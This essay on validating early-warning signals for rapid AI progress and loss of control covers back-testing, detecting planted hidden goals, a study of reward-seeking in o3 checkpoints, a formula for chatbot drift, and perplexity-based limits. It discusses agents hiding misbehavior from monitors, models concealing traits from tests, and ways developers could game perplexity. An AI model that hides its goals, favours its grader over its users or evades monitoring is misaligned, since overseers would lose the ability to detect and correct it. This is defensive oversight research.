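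Testing a signal on small events is useful only if the large event resembles them. Sarma and colleagues describe a gradual view of AI progress, in which AI will speed up AI research slightly, then modestly, and only then dramatically. On that view, there should be plenty of small cases to learn from. On the opposing view, the feedback could compress years of progress into weeks or months inside a laboratory, and the small cases might come too close together to be useful. Testing a signal on small events therefore assumes that progress will be gradual, which is one of the things the signal is supposed to help determine.

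Accidents with AI agents can similarly stand in for loss of control. If a monitoring system catches 95 of 100 agents that delete files they were not supposed to touch, it can probably catch agents that don't try to hide, but this is little evidence that it can catch one that does. A signal that misses ordinary accidents is unlikely to catch deliberate misbehavior, so accidents are more useful for ruling out signals than for confirming them.

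### Back-testing on earlier AI advances

Back-testing means applying a signal to old data as if nobody knew what happened next. The tester may use only the figures available on each date, and should choose the alert threshold on one set of advances and test it on another. Proverbio and colleagues used only the figures available on each date, but they had too few hives to test their thresholds on a separate set, so they treat those thresholds as exploratory.

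Anyone back-testing AI signals also has to decide which past advances were sudden. Sarma and colleagues cite research arguing that some apparent jumps in ability come from how people score the test. Suppose a task has ten steps, a model must get all of them right, and each step succeeds independently of the others. As the model's success rate per step rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, its success rate on the whole task rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. Someone who tracked only completed tasks would see a breakthrough that they could have anticipated by tracking individual steps. Finding such cases is one of the more useful results of back-testing because it suggests which measurement to collect next time.

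Some past advances may not have been entirely real. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects on which GPT-3 had scored about 43%. But Sarma and colleagues report that when researchers removed answer options from the test, GPT-4 correctly guessed the missing ones 57% of the time, so it may have seen the questions in training. A signal that appeared to predict GPT-4's score might therefore have partly predicted the effect of leaked questions rather than a gain in knowledge.

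The main limit of back-testing is that people did almost all of the research behind past advances. If AI systems took over that research, the relationship between investment and progress that held for human researchers might no longer hold. A back-test can show that a signal would have failed in the past, but a good result only shows that the signal would have worked while people did the research.

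### Models trained to have the trait

Researchers can also create the condition that a signal is meant to detect. For example, one team could train 20 models to pursue a hidden goal and 20 similar models without one, and a second team could examine all 40 without knowing which are which. If the second team's method flags 18 of the first group and one of the second, its detection rate is 90% and its false alarm rate is 5%. But with only 20 models in each group, the detection rate could be as low as 68% and the false alarm rate as high as 25%, at 95% confidence. The true uncertainty is even larger if all 40 models came from the same original model.

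A planted trait may be easier to find than one that develops by itself, because researchers tend to plant something simple and strong. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI avoided part of this problem in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model try to please whatever grades it, even when its users or developers want something else. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run without safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided with the grader more often.

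The researchers planted only beliefs, so the preference they measured came from ordinary training. This makes the result more relevant to real models than a test on an artificial trait would be. But nobody knows how strongly each version actually sought reward, so a detection rate can't be calculated. The measure rose during training, as expected, but the test covered only one training run.

Using both approaches seems better than choosing one. A planted trait gives error rates for an easy case, and a trait that appeared during normal training shows whether the method detects anything outside that case. Neither shows how the method would perform on a model that had learned to hide the trait from the test.

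### A formula for when a chatbot turns harmful

A chatbot can go from helpful to harmful answers in a single conversation. Researchers can run as many conversations as they like, so they can easily measure the error rates of a signal that predicts this shift. In October 2026, Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue* reported on a formula for predicting the shift, developed by physicists Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo of George Washington University.

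In *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, Johnson and Huo (2026) start from the vectors, or lists of numbers, that a language model uses to represent text. The dot product of two vectors is large when both are long and point in similar directions. Here C is the vector for the conversation so far, B is the vector for typical good answers, and D is the vector for typical bad answers. Johnson and Huo find B and D by averaging the vectors for a few example phrases, such as "The Earth is round" for B and "The Earth is flat" for D.

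If C·D is greater than C·B, the formula predicts bad content immediately. Otherwise the model begins with good content. Each good statement then becomes part of the conversation, and if good statements have a larger dot product with bad ones than with each other, the conversation drifts towards bad content. The number of good statements before the turn is roughly:

n* = (C·B − C·D) ÷ (B·D − B·B) × e^(C·B − B·B)

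For example, if C·B is 0.32, C·D is 0.19, B·D is 0.68 and B·B is 0.64, then n* is 3.25 × 0.73, or about 2.4. This rounds up to 3, so the model should turn after three good statements. If B·D is less than B·B, it should never turn.

Johnson and Huo tested the formula on seven models, asking each whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people. The formula correctly predicted whether the turn would come immediately or later in 19 of 21 cases, or 18 of 19 without two borderline ones. They compare this with coin tossing, which is a weak baseline. Their earlier paper, *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026), covered six of the seven models and included a better baseline, a rule that always predicts an immediate turn. That rule was right in 13 of 18 cases and the formula in 16. The three-case advantage is encouraging but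 small, and it comes from only three questions put to similar models.

The event in these tests is also milder than "going rogue" suggests. In the earlier paper's check of whole sentences, "bad" covered harmful, wrong, off-topic and garbled text, and an old model like GPT-2 can ramble without being dangerous. Six of the seven models have at most 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the largest has 12 billion. Negation also causes errors, because "The Earth is not flat" has nearly the same vector as "The Earth is flat".

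The internal vectors of commercial chatbots are not public, so Johnson and Huo could only check whether published results had the pattern the formula implies. One data set contains 207,443 chatbot replies from conversations with 19 people who had experienced harm. The next reply was more likely to be harmful when a larger share of the conversation so far was harmful, while the length of the conversation made no clear difference. This fits the formula, but because all 19 people had experienced harm, the data can't show how often the same build-up occurs in conversations that end well, the problem Boettiger and Hastings described.

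These problems can all be fixed. Someone with access to a current model's vectors could run 10,000 varied conversations, record the formula's prediction before each reply, and count every kind of error. This would measure the detection rate for a real harm, provided the example phrases included that harm. It could show whether a warning based on a model's internal state can work at all, though it would not give a detection rate for loss of control.

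### How forecasters have read the indicators

Forecasts of nearer milestones can test the people who interpret the signals. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it reached $100 billion in July. Todd was more bullish than most, yet he had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of the year, and models had already scored about three times that by September.

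Expecting the next milestones sooner is a reasonable correction, but the forecasts provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. If AI progressed faster than people expected, forecasts of revenue, mathematics and programming would all miss in the same direction for the same reason. Progress was also rapid during this period, which makes any forecaster who always predicts rapid progress look skilled. Only a slowdown could show whether the company leaders had better judgement or just higher expectations.

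Success on near-term questions may not carry over to distant ones. Sarma and colleagues note that someone can be well calibrated on whether a model will pass a given score next year but badly calibrated on when AI will match people in general. They also see no empirical basis for weighing AI researchers' knowledge of the field against superforecasters' skill at forecasting. Todd's results favour the researchers, but they come from questions about short-term progress.

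Forecasts by the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, show how much one group's reading of the evidence can change. In January 2026 the project pushed back its forecast for AI that can write software autonomously, from about 2027 to the early 2030s. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November shifted its forecasts sharply earlier. All of the update's authors now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development substantially. Previously, the author who expected it soonest had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

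Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. The dispute over how much of Anthropic's faster research is due to AI shows how uncertain such estimates are, and nobody knows how often such a speed-up leads to full automation. Making large revisions is better than refusing to revise, but a government that had based its plans on the January forecast would have had to replace them ten months later.

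Forecasts can be checked for overreaction before the event happens. If a forecaster gives an event probability p, their uncertainty can be measured as p × (1 − p). If they update correctly, the squared changes in p should add up, on average, to the fall in uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster goes from 50% to 20% and then to 60%. The squared changes add up to 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, but uncertainty has fallen only from 0.25 to 0.24. Because the rule holds only on average, one question is weak evidence, but the same pattern over fifty unrelated questions would be good evidence that the forecaster was reacting to noise. The AI Futures Project's two revisions concern different events, so the rule does not apply to them directly, but any group that regularly publishes probabilities for a fixed event could test its own forecasts this way.

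### Evidence that both sides can explain

Scoring forecasts works only if the forecasters disagree about something observable. Participants at CSET's workshop on AI research automation often had no such disagreement. As in the earlier examples of computer use and task automation, people who expected rapid progress and people who expected a plateau could each explain the other side's evidence without changing their own view. Toner and colleagues add that not having seen a bottleneck is just as ambiguous, because there may be none or AI may not have reached it yet.

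A remedy is for each side to write down beforehand how likely a signal would be if its own view were right. The ratio of the two answers is the likelihood ratio implied by their views. The observations below are based on indicators that Toner and colleagues discuss, but the probabilities are illustrative.

| Observation at one laboratory by the end of 2027 | Probability if progress will accelerate | Probability if it will plateau | Likelihood ratio |
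|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments designed by AI use more than half of experimental computing | 70% | 20% | 3.5 |
| AI writes more than 95% of the code | 95% | 85% | 1.1 |
| Researchers keep taking on new kinds of work that AI can't do | 25% | 75% | 0.33 |

An observer who starts at even odds would move to 78% for acceleration after the first observation alone, 53% after the second alone and 25% after the third alone. The table therefore shows, before anyone gathers data, that the second observation is hardly worth collecting. The table also makes later excuses harder, because a sceptic who gave the first observation a 20% chance can't say afterwards that it was always going to happen.

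Each side has an incentive to protect itself by giving a vague answer. Suppose a sceptic privately thinks the first observation has a 20% chance but says 70%, so that the observation won't count against a plateau if it occurs. A scoring rule can penalise this. The Brier score, for example, is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. Given the sceptic's private estimate, the expected score is 0.41 for saying 70% and 0.16 for saying 20%.

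Explanations for a failure should also come with dates. If optimists blame a model's trouble with a mouse and keyboard on poor software tools, they should say when better tools will arrive and what score the model will then reach. The same method could help with another disagreement at the workshop, over whether AI that can do AI research would soon be able to do many other things. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking whether AI systems need less data to learn a new task as research becomes more automated. People who expect abilities to spread quickly should predict a clear drop in the data needed, and those who expect a long lag should predict little or no drop.

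These likelihood ratios are still opinions, so they can't replace error rates from past cases, and both sides may be wrong about how AI research works. But with the ratios stated, new evidence can count against one side's position before the target event happens.

### When prevention looks like a false alarm

A response that prevents the event also removes the evidence that the warning was right. In the earlier example, which covered 1,000 years with a base rate of 2%, a signal appeared in 116 years and an event followed in 18 of them. The table shows what an observer would record if people started to respond to every signal.

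| | No response | Response prevents two-thirds of the events it targets | Response prevents all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals | 116 | 116 | 116 |
| Signals followed by the event | 18 | 6 | 0 |
| Events without a signal | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Apparent predictive value | 15.5% | 5.2% | 0% |
| Apparent detection rate | 90% | 75% | 0% |

If responding to an alarm always prevents the event, the signal appears worthless, because all 116 alarms look false and the only recorded events are the two that came without warning. An official who saw these figures would probably cancel the programme, and 18 more events would then occur over the next 1,000 years.

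Warnings can also bring an event closer, which makes a signal look more predictive than it was. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, an observation about the progress of computer chips that companies turned into a shared timetable. Gordon Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. A widely believed forecast that AI will soon automate AI research could likewise attract the money and talent that make it happen.

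The honey bee study avoided this problem because treatment did not depend on the alarm. If a beekeeper had treated each hive when its alarm went off, every colony saved would have counted as a false alarm. A company can copy this design when mistakes do little harm. Suppose it flags some low-risk agent tasks as suspicious and gives a random half of them extra review. If 6% of the unreviewed tasks cause damage and 2% of the reviewed ones do, the flag is right at least 6% of the time, and review prevents about two-thirds of the damage.

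Because nobody should let a possible catastrophe unfold just to test a warning, the next best evidence comes from the steps before the harm. If a laboratory tightens its controls after a warning, it can count the attempts that the new controls block and check whether the old ones would have let them through. It can also test a copy of the model without the new protections in a sealed environment. Whoever issues the warning should state at the time what they expect to happen if nobody responds, and by when, because it is easy to misremember later how serious the danger seemed.

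## Combining signals and keeping them valid once people act on them

A single signal with a likelihood ratio of 9 raises a 2% probability to only 15.5%, so anyone considering an expensive response will want a second signal. If the second also has a likelihood ratio of 9 and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, the probability rises to about 62% (the odds go from 2:98 to 18:98 to 162:98). If the second only repeats the first, as when two newspapers report the same figure from the same laboratory, the probability stays at 15.5%.

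Most pairs fall in between. Suppose each of two signals gives ten false alarms in 100 quiet years. If they were independent, they would share about one false alarm. If they share eight, the second signal accompanies 80% of the first signal's false alarms. Even if it also accompanies every correct alarm, it adds a likelihood ratio of only 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, and the probability rises to less than 19%. People can count shared false alarms before the target event has ever happened, because the count uses only quiet years.

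The absence of a signal is also evidence. If two independent signals each have a 90% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate, and only one appears, the evidence cancels out and the probability returns to its original 2%. Someone who records the signals that appear but not the ones that don't will end up far too worried.

### Any one signal or several at once

If twelve independent signals each have a 10% false alarm rate, at least one will give a false alarm in about 72% of periods (1 − 0.9^12). A government that responded to any one of them would respond in most periods. The usual remedy is to require several signals at once before responding, which reduces false alarms but misses more events.

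The table assumes a 50% detection rate for each of the twelve signals and a 2% base rate. The last column also assumes that an unrelated cause sets off all twelve signals in 5% of the years when no event is coming.

| Signals required | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Predictive value | Predictive value with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | Almost 100% | 72% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Three | 98% | 11% | 15% | 11% |
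| Four | 93% | 2.6% | 42% | 20% |
| Five | 81% | 0.4% | 79% | 23% |
| Six | 61% | 0.05% | 96% | 20% |

If the signals are independent and a response costing 1 avoids a loss of 20, requiring four signals before responding costs the least. The total over 1,000 years is about 73, compared with 723 for responding to any one signal. If the avoidable loss is 200, requiring three signals costs the least. Responding to any one signal still makes sense for very low-cost responses, such as asking an analyst to take a closer look.

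Requiring five signals gives a predictive value of 79% without the shared cause, but no rule in the table does better than 23% with it. A new training method that raises every test score could be such a cause. Adding one indicator that the shared cause doesn't affect would probably help more than adding ten that it does.

Counting also gives weak signals the same weight as strong ones. In the earlier example of one laboratory, the share of code written by AI had a likelihood ratio of 1.1, while AI's share of experimental computing had a ratio of 3.5. Multiplying the ratios of independent signals would weight them properly, but for AI those ratios are mostly opinions. A count is cruder but much easier to audit. It seems reasonable to discard any signal with a ratio below about 2 and count the rest.

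### Capability indices and time horizons

In 2024, progress sped up on both the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon. Epoch AI puts the acceleration at 90% for the index and 40% for time horizons, and describes the two as consistent. The two measures have too much in common for this agreement to count as confirmation.

Besides relying heavily on programming tasks, the two measures test many of the same models. They also turn test results into a capability figure in a similar way, with an S-shaped curve. The ECI's version is:

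score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. When α is 1, going from 50% to 73% counts as one unit of capability, and so does going from 73% to 88%. The calculation treats these gains as equal because it assumes that every benchmark follows a curve of this shape. The test results don't show that the gains are equal in any practical sense.

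Benchmark builders also aim for tasks that current models can partly do. If they changed how they chose tasks around the time reasoning models appeared, the trends in several measures could change slope together without a matching change in what models can do. Nobody has shown that this happened in 2024, but the agreement between the two measures doesn't rule it out.

Whether two signals are independent depends on which mistake is the concern. The ECI is a useful check on whether METR misjudged how long its tasks take people. But the two measures are close to a single signal if the concern is that developers trained heavily on tasks with checkable answers.

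Pretraining loss is a better signal to combine with either, because it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o3 showed how far loss and capability can diverge, and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports a similar pattern at Anthropic, drawing on Kaplan's December post. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. A jump in both measures would therefore be harder to attribute to reinforcement learning alone. But a weak relationship between two signals doesn't by itself make them worth combining, because a useless signal would also be unrelated to a good one.

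Sarma and colleagues think that comparing several imperfect signals matters more than finding one definitive measure. They suggest time horizons, scores on privately held benchmarks, and AI researchers' accounts of how much AI helps them. This mixture is sensible because the measures tend to fail differently. Leaked questions can inflate public benchmark scores but shouldn't affect private ones, and neither score depends on how productive people feel. However, researchers who have just seen METR's latest time-horizon chart may give more enthusiastic accounts, so it would be better to survey them before METR publishes it.

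### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it for control. Laboratories, however, had little reason to distort perplexity, which they used for years as a private research measure.

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that laboratories agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. Perplexity falls as models get better at predicting text, so a perplexity limit would be a minimum for new models. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued more broadly for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which perplexity doesn't measure directly.

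*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists several difficulties that Pachocki acknowledged. Perplexity is hard to compare across laboratories, is detached from tests that people can act on, and leaves out progress after pretraining. Its lowest possible value is also unknown, since no model can predict text perfectly and nobody knows how close one can get. Choosing an alert threshold is especially hard because perplexity is detached from practical tests. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of OpenAI's graph.

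Kaplan welcomed the data and called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objected to basing a limit on it. GPT-4.5 illustrates his first objection. According to Faisal, it had a lower loss than o3 (about 0.876 compared with 0.90) but also a lower capability score (137 compared with 149). A limit set between their losses would have blocked GPT-4.5, the less capable model, and allowed o3. Kaplan works for a competitor, and the scores come from Anthropic's own version of the index, but the 12-point gap is large enough that his objection probably holds even if the scores are somewhat wrong.

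His second objection is that the measure is easy to game. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, relays his view that a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that assigns zero probability to the letter Z could surely still be capable, but its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite.

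In a subtler version, a developer might train a model with a loss of 0.90 to give the correct token a one-in-a-million chance on 1% of the test text. Each of those tokens would then have a loss of 13.8, raising the average to 0.99 × 0.90 + 0.01 × 13.8, or about 1.03. At the rate METR calculated for OpenAI since February 2026, that increase would hide about ten months of progress.

Larsen and colleagues think auditors could catch obvious tricks by reading the training code and data, and by training a model further to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. But some cases would be unclear. A company might have good reasons to change how it divides text into tokens, or to train models to predict several tokens at once, and either change could make its perplexity figures hard to compare with earlier ones.

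A developer can also obey the limit honestly and put its effort elsewhere. Kaplan expects that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, the limit could hold perplexity steady while worsening the danger it was meant to control.

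In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress might continue under a perplexity limit. Among open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download and run, ECI scores at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as scores at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this applied to the leading laboratories, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress, but Ivanov is unsure that it does. The real effect could well be smaller, because the developers of these models were free to improve pretraining, whereas developers under a limit would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

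The limit would also make perplexity less useful as a warning. Researchers could keep finding better pretraining methods without using them in a large model, so published perplexity would stay flat while the potential for a sudden jump grew. Lorica notes Anthropic's concern that laboratories could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Larsen and colleagues add that a company could catch up very quickly if it broke the limit or the limit was relaxed, and that someone could steal the unused methods in the meantime. Anyone monitoring a laboratory under such a limit should therefore ask for results from small training runs with a fixed amount of computing, where new methods would still improve the results.

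Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think it would slow development, and that laboratories could amend a flawed standard more easily than agree on a new one. That seems right as long as having a first version doesn't become a reason not to improve it.

Kaplan's alternative, as Faisal describes it, would track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring systems, and how much AI has sped up AI research. Outside auditors working in the laboratories would check the figures. Developers could distort these measures too, for instance by testing a model with poor tools to lower its capability score. If a limit applies only when all three measures cross their thresholds, a developer can avoid it by distorting one. Applying the limit when any one crosses its threshold produces more false alarms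 but is harder to cheat, because the developer has to distort all three.

### Two laboratories with private warning systems

Even an honest warning may fail to change what competitors do. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, examines two competing laboratories, each with a private early warning system. Each laboratory must decide whether to take on a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

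The model's first result is a "hysteresis trap." Hysteresis is the tendency of a system to stay in one state after the conditions that produced it have changed. The laboratories in the model fear losing their position in the race, so they set their thresholds for acting too high, and even compelling warnings fail to produce a coordinated response.

This can happen under the earlier cost rule, by which acting is worthwhile when the probability of catastrophe exceeds the cost of acting divided by the avoidable loss. Suppose, using illustrative numbers that are not from the model, that a safety project costs each of two rival laboratories 1 and a catastrophe would cost each of them 20. If both undertake the project, they avoid the catastrophe, so the project is worthwhile above a probability of 5%. A laboratory that acts alone also falls behind its rival, which adds 4 to its cost and brings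 the total to 5. If the rival's work leaves half the danger in place, acting alone avoids a loss of only 10, and the threshold rises to 5 ÷ 10, or 50%. A warning that raises the probability to 15.5% would therefore justify joint action, but not action by one laboratory alone.

A better detector may not solve this, because both laboratories could believe the 15.5% figure and still carry on. It would help if they agreed, before the warning arrives, that each will act if the other does.

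The second result is that a rival has reason to distrust warnings from a laboratory that wants it to slow down, because that laboratory benefits from sharing alarming evidence and withholding reassuring evidence. The rival knows this and discounts whatever it receives. Suppose the warning system has a 90% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate, but the laboratory claims a warning 30% of the time when the system shows nothing. The rival will then hear a warning before 93% of events and in 37% of quiet periods. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 2.5, so a warning raises a 2% probability of an event to only 4.9%, just below the 5% at which even joint action becomes worthwhile.

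If the rival can check the evidence well enough to expose nine in ten invented warnings, the same message raises the probability to about 13%. This fits the model's conclusion that a warning is most credible when the rival can almost verify it. The loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic have published don't meet that standard. Faisal reports Kaplan's caution that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. A test set held by a third party would be an improvement, and Larsen and colleagues think one would be fairly easy to make.

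A model of two laboratories shows that the trap is possible, but not how strong it is in practice. In reality, there are more than two serious competitors, and governments can change their incentives. Laboratories do sometimes accept a delay without waiting for a rival to do the same. In late November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks, citing concerns about AI improving itself. But a delay that short is little evidence of whether a laboratory would give up a year.

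### Fixed triggers and continuing assessment

A fixed trigger ties a threshold to a response that people agreed on in advance. The race model provides the best argument for using one. Once a warning arrives, each laboratory knows what it would lose by stopping and has a strong incentive to question the evidence. It is easier to accept a rule before anyone knows whom it will hurt, and rivals can base their plans on a rule more easily than on a promise to consider the evidence carefully.

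Fixed triggers also save time. In the earlier example, capability doubled every 105 days, tests were 90 days apart and a response took 60 days, so the alert threshold was 37% of the critical level. If officials needed another 90 days to decide what the result meant, the threshold would have to fall to about 21%.

Sarma and colleagues also recommend explicit triggers, but theirs prompt people to reassess their assumptions rather than start a particular response. The best argument for this approach is that the same figure can mean different things at different times. A model that finds software vulnerabilities is more dangerous if attackers can exploit them faster than defenders can repair them, and Sarma and colleagues want safety measures to account for that balance. They argue that if transformative AI could arrive in the late 2020s, annual assessments will be too slow, and monitoring should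 look more like quantitative finance, with several indicators updated in real time.

Continuing assessment can also catch a development that nobody thought to write a trigger for, and it doesn't give developers an exact number to stay under. But a committee can go on assessing indefinitely, particularly if acting would be expensive.

A default response could combine the advantages of automatic rules and judgement. When an indicator crosses its threshold, a limited and reversible response would begin automatically, such as extra testing or a hold on wider internal use, so disagreement would not prevent action. Officials would then have, say, 30 days to extend, end or replace it, and would have to publish their reasons. The automatic response should be small because the threshold may have been badly chosen. Larger decisions, such as halting a training programme, should still require judgement.

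Some rules barely depend on a measured threshold. Faisal describes Amodei's proposal that laboratories wait a set number of days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it internally for AI research. A developer can't shorten the wait by lowering a score slightly, although it could argue that a model doesn't advance the frontier. The wait also gives evaluators time to test the model before it changes how the laboratory works.

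### Reviewing, replacing and retiring a signal

Every signal needs a review date. It should also be reviewed whenever developers change how they train models or the consequences of the signal change. A change in consequences, such as a regulator attaching a penalty to the signal, is easy to overlook because the indicator looks the same afterward.

| What reviewers find | What to do |
|---|---|
| Someone changed the definition, the data or the test conditions | Recalculate the old values, or start a new series |
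| Models have become more capable at the same value of the indicator | Move the alert threshold |
| The best models complete nearly all of the test | Bring in harder tasks |
| A private version of the test shows a different trend | Investigate leaked questions or gaming before using the public version again |
| The indicator would read the same in every plausible future | Retire it |
| No decision depends on it any more | Retire it |

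Ivanov's method is a good way to check whether a threshold has drifted. The best ECI scores have risen by about 14 points a year. If the 52% figure applied to them, capability at a fixed perplexity would rise by about seven points a year, so a perplexity limit chosen to keep models below a score of 150 would allow scores up to about 157 a year later.

Computing power has become a less reliable signal in a similar way. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Faisal reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Better methods had let developers train more capable models with fewer operations, so a reporting threshold at that level would have missed these models.

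Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, according to Sarma and colleagues, so work on replacements has to start early. If a new test takes nine months to build and should run alongside the old one for six, work on it has to begin within nine months of the old one's release. During the overlap, testers can run the same models on both tests and work out which new score corresponds to the old alert threshold. Without the overlap, nobody can tell whether a jump in scores at the changeover came from the models or from the test.

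Sarma and colleagues also suggest refreshing test questions every month or generating them as the model runs, and keeping held-out questions under strict access controls. Keeping at least one such test free of any reward or penalty would help. If the indicator that triggers a response starts to look better while the test without consequences does not, gaming is a likely explanation.

People should write down the conditions for retiring a signal when they adopt it, and should not retire one while its alarm is active. Otherwise a laboratory or ministry could drop a signal because the result was unwelcome. They should keep the old readings on record, including false alarms, because future estimates of the signal's error rates depend on them. If no replacement is ready, the entry should read "not measured" from the day they retire the signal.
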